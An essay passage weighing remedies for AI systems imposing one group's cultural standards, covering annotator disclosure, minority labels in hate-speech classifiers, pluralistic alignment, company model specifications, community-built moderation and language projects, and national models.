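The chatbot could answer the last question by explaining what different people believe and why. That may be the most widely acceptable reply, but it isn't neutral. The father may think it treats a plain sin as a matter of taste, and the young man may feel that it treats his life as a topic for debate. If the company chooses this reply anyway, it would have to show that it chose fairly, because it can't claim that everyone agrees with the reply's content.

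## Who should set the standards, and do the proposed remedies work?

A company that can't claim everyone agrees with its chatbot's answers could share or give up the power to choose them. Proposed remedies range from stating who made a dataset to letting a community or country run its own technology. Under the working definition, imposition ends if the standard stops being one group's, if nobody applies it to outsiders, or if outsiders get a say in it or can easily opt out. A remedy can also do none of these and only give someone else control of the standard.

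### Disclosing who made it

The mildest remedy is to disclose who made the system while leaving every decision with the developer. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which record whose language a dataset contains, which variety it is and the setting in which it was collected. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, count such documents as a way to hold builders accountable. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, also want makers to publish summary figures on who their annotators are and where they live. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, like most people psychologists study.) The paper cites a 2018 report in which 75% of annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a popular annotation site, were from the United States and 16% from India.

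Readers can spot gaps more easily when researchers disclose their backgrounds and their ties to the projects they study. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight AI projects and states that two of its four authors had worked on the teams behind three of the projects. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation tool built with Hindus and Chakmas, an Indigenous people, in Bangladesh. The paper states that seven of its eight authors are Bengali and the eighth has a North Indian background, so readers can see that none of them is Chakma.

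But people's backgrounds are a weak guide to their judgments. People in the same country disagree so much about what is offensive that knowing the annotators were American reveals little about how they labelled a particular post. Disclosure also gives no say to the people the system judges. Mihalcea and colleagues set out a vision but don't test whether publishing this information changes what developers do. Even with disclosure, all three conditions of imposition can still hold, though the first becomes easier to check.

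### Keeping the outvoted labels

Developers could train a system on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of them.

In 42.6% of the split posts in the test set, the annotators divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues treat this as a sign that people draw the line between the two in different places. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put a third of the split posts there.

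The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels provide better evidence. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had probably read the post carefully and drawn different conclusions from it.

The team trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained the first on the majority's label and the second on the shares of the vote, so a 2–1 split became 67% hate speech and 33% offensive. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 posts, and it averaged those outputs to classify a post.

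| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of the vote | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that three interventions failed to recover accuracy on contested posts, and that the remedy has to come earlier, when makers design the labels and recruit the annotators. But one of the three interventions is the ordinary majority vote, so they tested only two alternatives to it. The model with separate outputs averages them at the end, so the majority can again outvote the minority, as the researchers acknowledge.

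The paper's measure of success is also a poor fit for the question. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority's label, which is what the paper criticises, so a model that had learned the outvoted annotators' views perfectly would score worse. One of a post's own three annotators, picked at random, would match the majority on 67% of the split posts and on all of the unanimous ones, a gap of 33 points, which is larger than any of the models' gaps. The model trained on majority votes matched the majority on 58% of split posts and the outvoted annotator on 29%, the same two-to-one ratio as the votes.

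So the experiment doesn't settle whether separate labels serve minorities better. But the model with separate outputs was much less confident when it was wrong, so a website could send posts with low-confidence predictions to a human moderator instead of removing them automatically.

Muhumuza and colleagues would also replace the three labels with a scale, such as 1 to 5, and recruit annotators from the communities that the posts attack. They acknowledge that these annotators would spend their working day reading abuse of people like themselves. The annotators would need proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

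Somebody must still turn a split vote into a decision. Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, predicts how each annotator would vote and lets the developer choose how much weight each group gets. A developer could use it to give Muslims most of the votes on posts about Muslims. This would give them much more influence on the standard, but the developer could later take it away. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test jury learning because HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were.

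### Models that offer several views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a single model could reflect people's different values. Suppose the young man asks whether it is wrong to love another man, and 95% of people in his country think it is.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model would do | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present every reasonable answer | Whoever decides which answers are reasonable |
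| Distributional | Say "yes, it is wrong" in about 95 of 100 such conversations | Whoever chooses the population to copy |
| Steerable | Answer from a particular viewpoint, such as a cleric's or a gay activist's | Whoever gives the model its instructions |

The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in a society find acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Deciding which answers are reasonable is hard, and they warn that a badly defined window can produce false balance, in which a fringe claim gets the same treatment as a well-supported one. The answer "no, it isn't wrong" may fall outside the window in the young man's country, and "yes, it's wrong" may fall outside it in Amsterdam, so a developer who uses one window for both places imposes it on at least one of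 them.

Building such models is becoming easier. One earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several views by itself.

Covering the range of views is also easier than giving each its proper weight, as Majer and colleagues found with book reviews. A reader of a single answer might not mind if rare views come up too seldom. But if millions of people get their first impression of a dispute from a chatbot, fewer of them will encounter the rare views than do now.

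A developer can steer a model through cultural prompting or by training it to predict what a particular user or group prefers, a method covered in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). It is hard to check whether a steered model applies the values it has been given. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions with the policies of different organisations. In one area, models got a similar share of the final answers right even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A test of answers alone could therefore pass a model that applied somebody else's values.

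Steering comes closest to ending the imposition of standards if users control it, because they can then change the standard. In a finished app, however, the developer usually controls the steering.

### What the companies write, and whom they ask

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, makes this order of control explicit by giving every instruction one of five levels of authority. OpenAI's own instructions have the top two levels, called root and system. Developers' instructions come next, then users', then guidelines that the context of a conversation can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action. A user who asks for the model's opinion then gets an argument against affirmative action, and may not know about the developer's instruction.

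The Spec combines fixed limits with a respectful tone on cultural differences. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" and rules out persecution and mass surveillance everywhere, so a model that followed the Spec would refuse to help the police officer search for gay people. One example in the Spec concerns jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why many communities value them and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The Spec considers it judgmental and disrespectful to answer that modern courts should probably replace them. This seems a sensible default for a curious student, although a woman who had lost her case before a jirga might find it too polite. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mostly concern teenagers and how models should handle false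 premises, and mention no change on culture.

OpenAI has asked outsiders what they think of its rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

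The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. If it measures agreement on which of two responses is better, guessing would already reach 50%. OpenAI also admits that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. If so, some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's rules.

People who read no English could not take part, and OpenAI chose the prompts. It focused on preferences that the participants shared and left their disagreements, including what it calls "cultural divides", for future research. Those disagreements matter most to the question of imposed standards.

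The participants had some influence on the defaults, but OpenAI made the final decisions. It used the results to draft changes to the Spec, and its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't check with the participants that the drafts reflected what people had meant, and they were less likely to accept a change to a rule with high authority. The September 2025 release notes credit public input for clearer wording about confidential instructions and for "several other improvements", which they don't list.

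*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons that could kill huge numbers of people or producing sexual material about children. Hardly anyone anywhere would object to these rules, so they don't count as one group's standard.

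For nearly everything else, Anthropic relies on the model's judgment. It wants people from many ethical traditions to find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy", and wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no moral consensus. It concedes that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions and aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can live with. That admission is more candid than a claim of neutrality, but the approach is harder to check than OpenAI's worked examples because two people can easily disagree about whether an answer was culturally savvy.

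The constitution lists Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors and also credits three other people, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. The Claude models are earlier versions of the product, so consulting them doesn't bring in an outside group. The acknowledgements don't name the external reviewers, so a reader can't tell which traditions they know or what they changed.

Both companies publish their rules, so people can dispute those rules, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. But neither company's published rules give users a vote or a right of appeal.

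### Moderation based on minorities' own explanations

The Bangladeshi tool Mod-Guide takes its standard from the people whom a majority's moderation tends to overlook. Das and colleagues were interested in speech that isn't openly hateful but still dismisses or misrepresents a minority. The tool works in three steps:

1. For a month in 2024, eleven Hindus and eleven Chakmas used private online groups to share posts they found insensitive and explain why, citing scripture, human rights documents and their own experience. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about Chakmas.
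2. When somebody submits a text, a program searches this collection for the most similar passages.
3. GPT-4 receives those passages along with the text and writes feedback in Bengali, in the role of a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector.

Das and colleagues preferred this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, to retraining the model because it lets people see which explanation led to which feedback and lets a community add to the collection at any time.

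One post mocked people who want the army to leave the hills, a region where many Chakmas live and where Indigenous people have suffered displacement and violence. On its own, GPT-4 flagged nothing insensitive in the post. When given the community's explanations, it described the post as dismissive and suggested inviting the other side to a discussion. An expert on Indigenous rights judged the second response more accurate. But in another post, which contained both a demeaning term for ethnic minorities and an obscene insult to Indigenous women, GPT-4 addressed the term and missed the insult, with or without the community's material.

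The evidence that the explanations improve accuracy comes from two experts who looked at ten posts. Those posts came from the collection itself, so the program could look up the community's explanation of the very post it was judging, and the test doesn't show how it would handle a new one. The participants had found every post in the collection insensitive, so the test also couldn't show whether the program wrongly flags acceptable posts. Das and colleagues also asked 15 people which feedback was most useful, but they were comparing the five roles, not feedback with and without the explanations.

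The tool still leaves the two minorities dependent on other people's systems. It runs on an American company's model, and the team translated all the material into Bengali, the majority's language.

Mod-Guide also applies the minorities' standard to people who had no say in it. In one post, a Muslim wrote that his faith gave him no reason to guard Hindu idols and asked people to call him if any needed breaking. As mediator, Mod-Guide advised rewording this to promote mutual respect. The imposition is slight because he can ignore the advice. An offer to smash other people's idols would also break most communities' rules anyway. But if a platform used the same collection to delete posts, a Muslim who only stated his religion's objection to idols could lose his post under a Hindu standard.

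The people a remark targets are usually the best judges of whether it demeans them. But deleting the remark also affects the person who wrote it, so the targets' judgment shouldn't be the only one that counts. A fair platform could let Hindus and Chakmas define what insults them, agree with the wider public on how to respond to those insults, and let the writer appeal.

### Languages in their speakers' hands

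In community-built projects, the speakers decide what to make as well as what counts as offensive. The best-known example is Masakhane, a network of researchers, translators and other volunteers that builds language technology for African languages. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto and colleagues reported that Masakhane's members had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 of these languages, with help from people without formal training in the field. Koch and Giunchiglia cite this work as evidence that local expertise improves the resources and their relevance.

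Running a language project doesn't guarantee a community control over the training data. Masakhane's early translation systems relied heavily on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, because few other texts existed in so many African languages. Systems trained on it may translate religious language better than everyday conversation.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, went further by keeping control of the data. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in ten days and used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Its licence lets others use the data only for projects that benefit Māori. Here the people the standard applies to set it themselves. But the licence prevents outside researchers from freely testing or improving on the work, and it can't protect Māori speech that is already online. When OpenAI released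 Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the web, Te Hiku's staff objected that its training data included Māori speech used without Māori consent.

Some communities may not want the technology at all. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Steven Bird writes that many Indigenous people, after generations of exploitation, react badly to the idea that their languages are data for outsiders to collect. He argues that treating Indigenous knowledge as a commodity can weaken the authority of the people who look after it, and so repeat what endangered the language. On this view, a researcher who builds an unwanted translator imposes a goal on the community, even if the translator works well.

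Bird's argument is a strong reason to ask a community first, but Okin's question about who speaks for a group also applies. Elders may want to keep their language out of machines, while a granddaughter in the city would love to dictate messages in it. If the elders' refusal binds her, she is also subject to a standard she didn't choose.

Local projects also need a lot of labour. The eight that Dennison and colleagues studied offer free services in 18 languages, including a chatbot for cattle and crop advice and health text messages that reach some 350,000 women. Interviews with 17 developers and local experts suggested that people mattered more than technical skill. Staff had to collect local vocabulary, check answers and watch for dangerous mistakes, and projects rarely grew beyond a pilot without institutional support. Six of the eight depended on a technology company for the technical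 work.

The researchers chose only projects that had active users, which excluded those that had failed. They contrast these projects with One Laptop per Child, which gave cheap computers to schoolchildren in poorer countries. Many of the laptops went unused or became toys because teachers had no training, nobody had adapted the lessons, and schools lacked electricity or internet.

### A model for each country

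Governments have more money than most communities and can give a model to everyone in a school system at once. In February 2026, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the country's curriculum and teaching methods. The company argues in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that few countries can develop leading models themselves and that most would rather adapt an existing one. This may be true, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells access to such a model.

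A localised ChatGPT gives a country less control than OpenAI's term for such systems, "sovereign", suggests. OpenAI states that localisation can change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires the model to omit something, each affected answer must include a note on what kind of information is missing and why. In Estonia, the state can shape the lessons, but OpenAI has final authority over the model's rules.

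A country that builds its own model has more control. Swiss public universities built Apertus in 2025, an open model that covers Romansh and Swiss German as well as the bigger languages. But a model built for one region doesn't necessarily fit opinion there, as the Arabic model Jais showed.

National control also doesn't settle whose norms will prevail within the country. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and the state is moving all its schools to teaching in Estonian. A chatbot that follows the national curriculum will probably follow that policy too. Estonian-speaking pupils may welcome it as a relief from American English, but Russian-speaking pupils may see it as one more institution that treats Estonian as more important than their own language.

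A Bangladeshi national model could have a similar effect on the Chakma. If its makers trained it on typical Bangladeshi text and consulted typical citizens, it would mostly reflect Bengali Muslims, and the Chakma would be subject to a standard set in Dhaka instead of California. They might even be worse off, because OpenAI's rules forbid using its models for persecution, while a government that owned a model could change such a rule at will.

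Neither Estonians nor Chakmas can vote out a foreign company's board, so foreign control isn't a better alternative. But moving control of a model into the country isn't enough to protect a minority there. The minority would also need seats on the body that writes the national model's rules, and a court or regulator outside the government's control that could overturn those rules.
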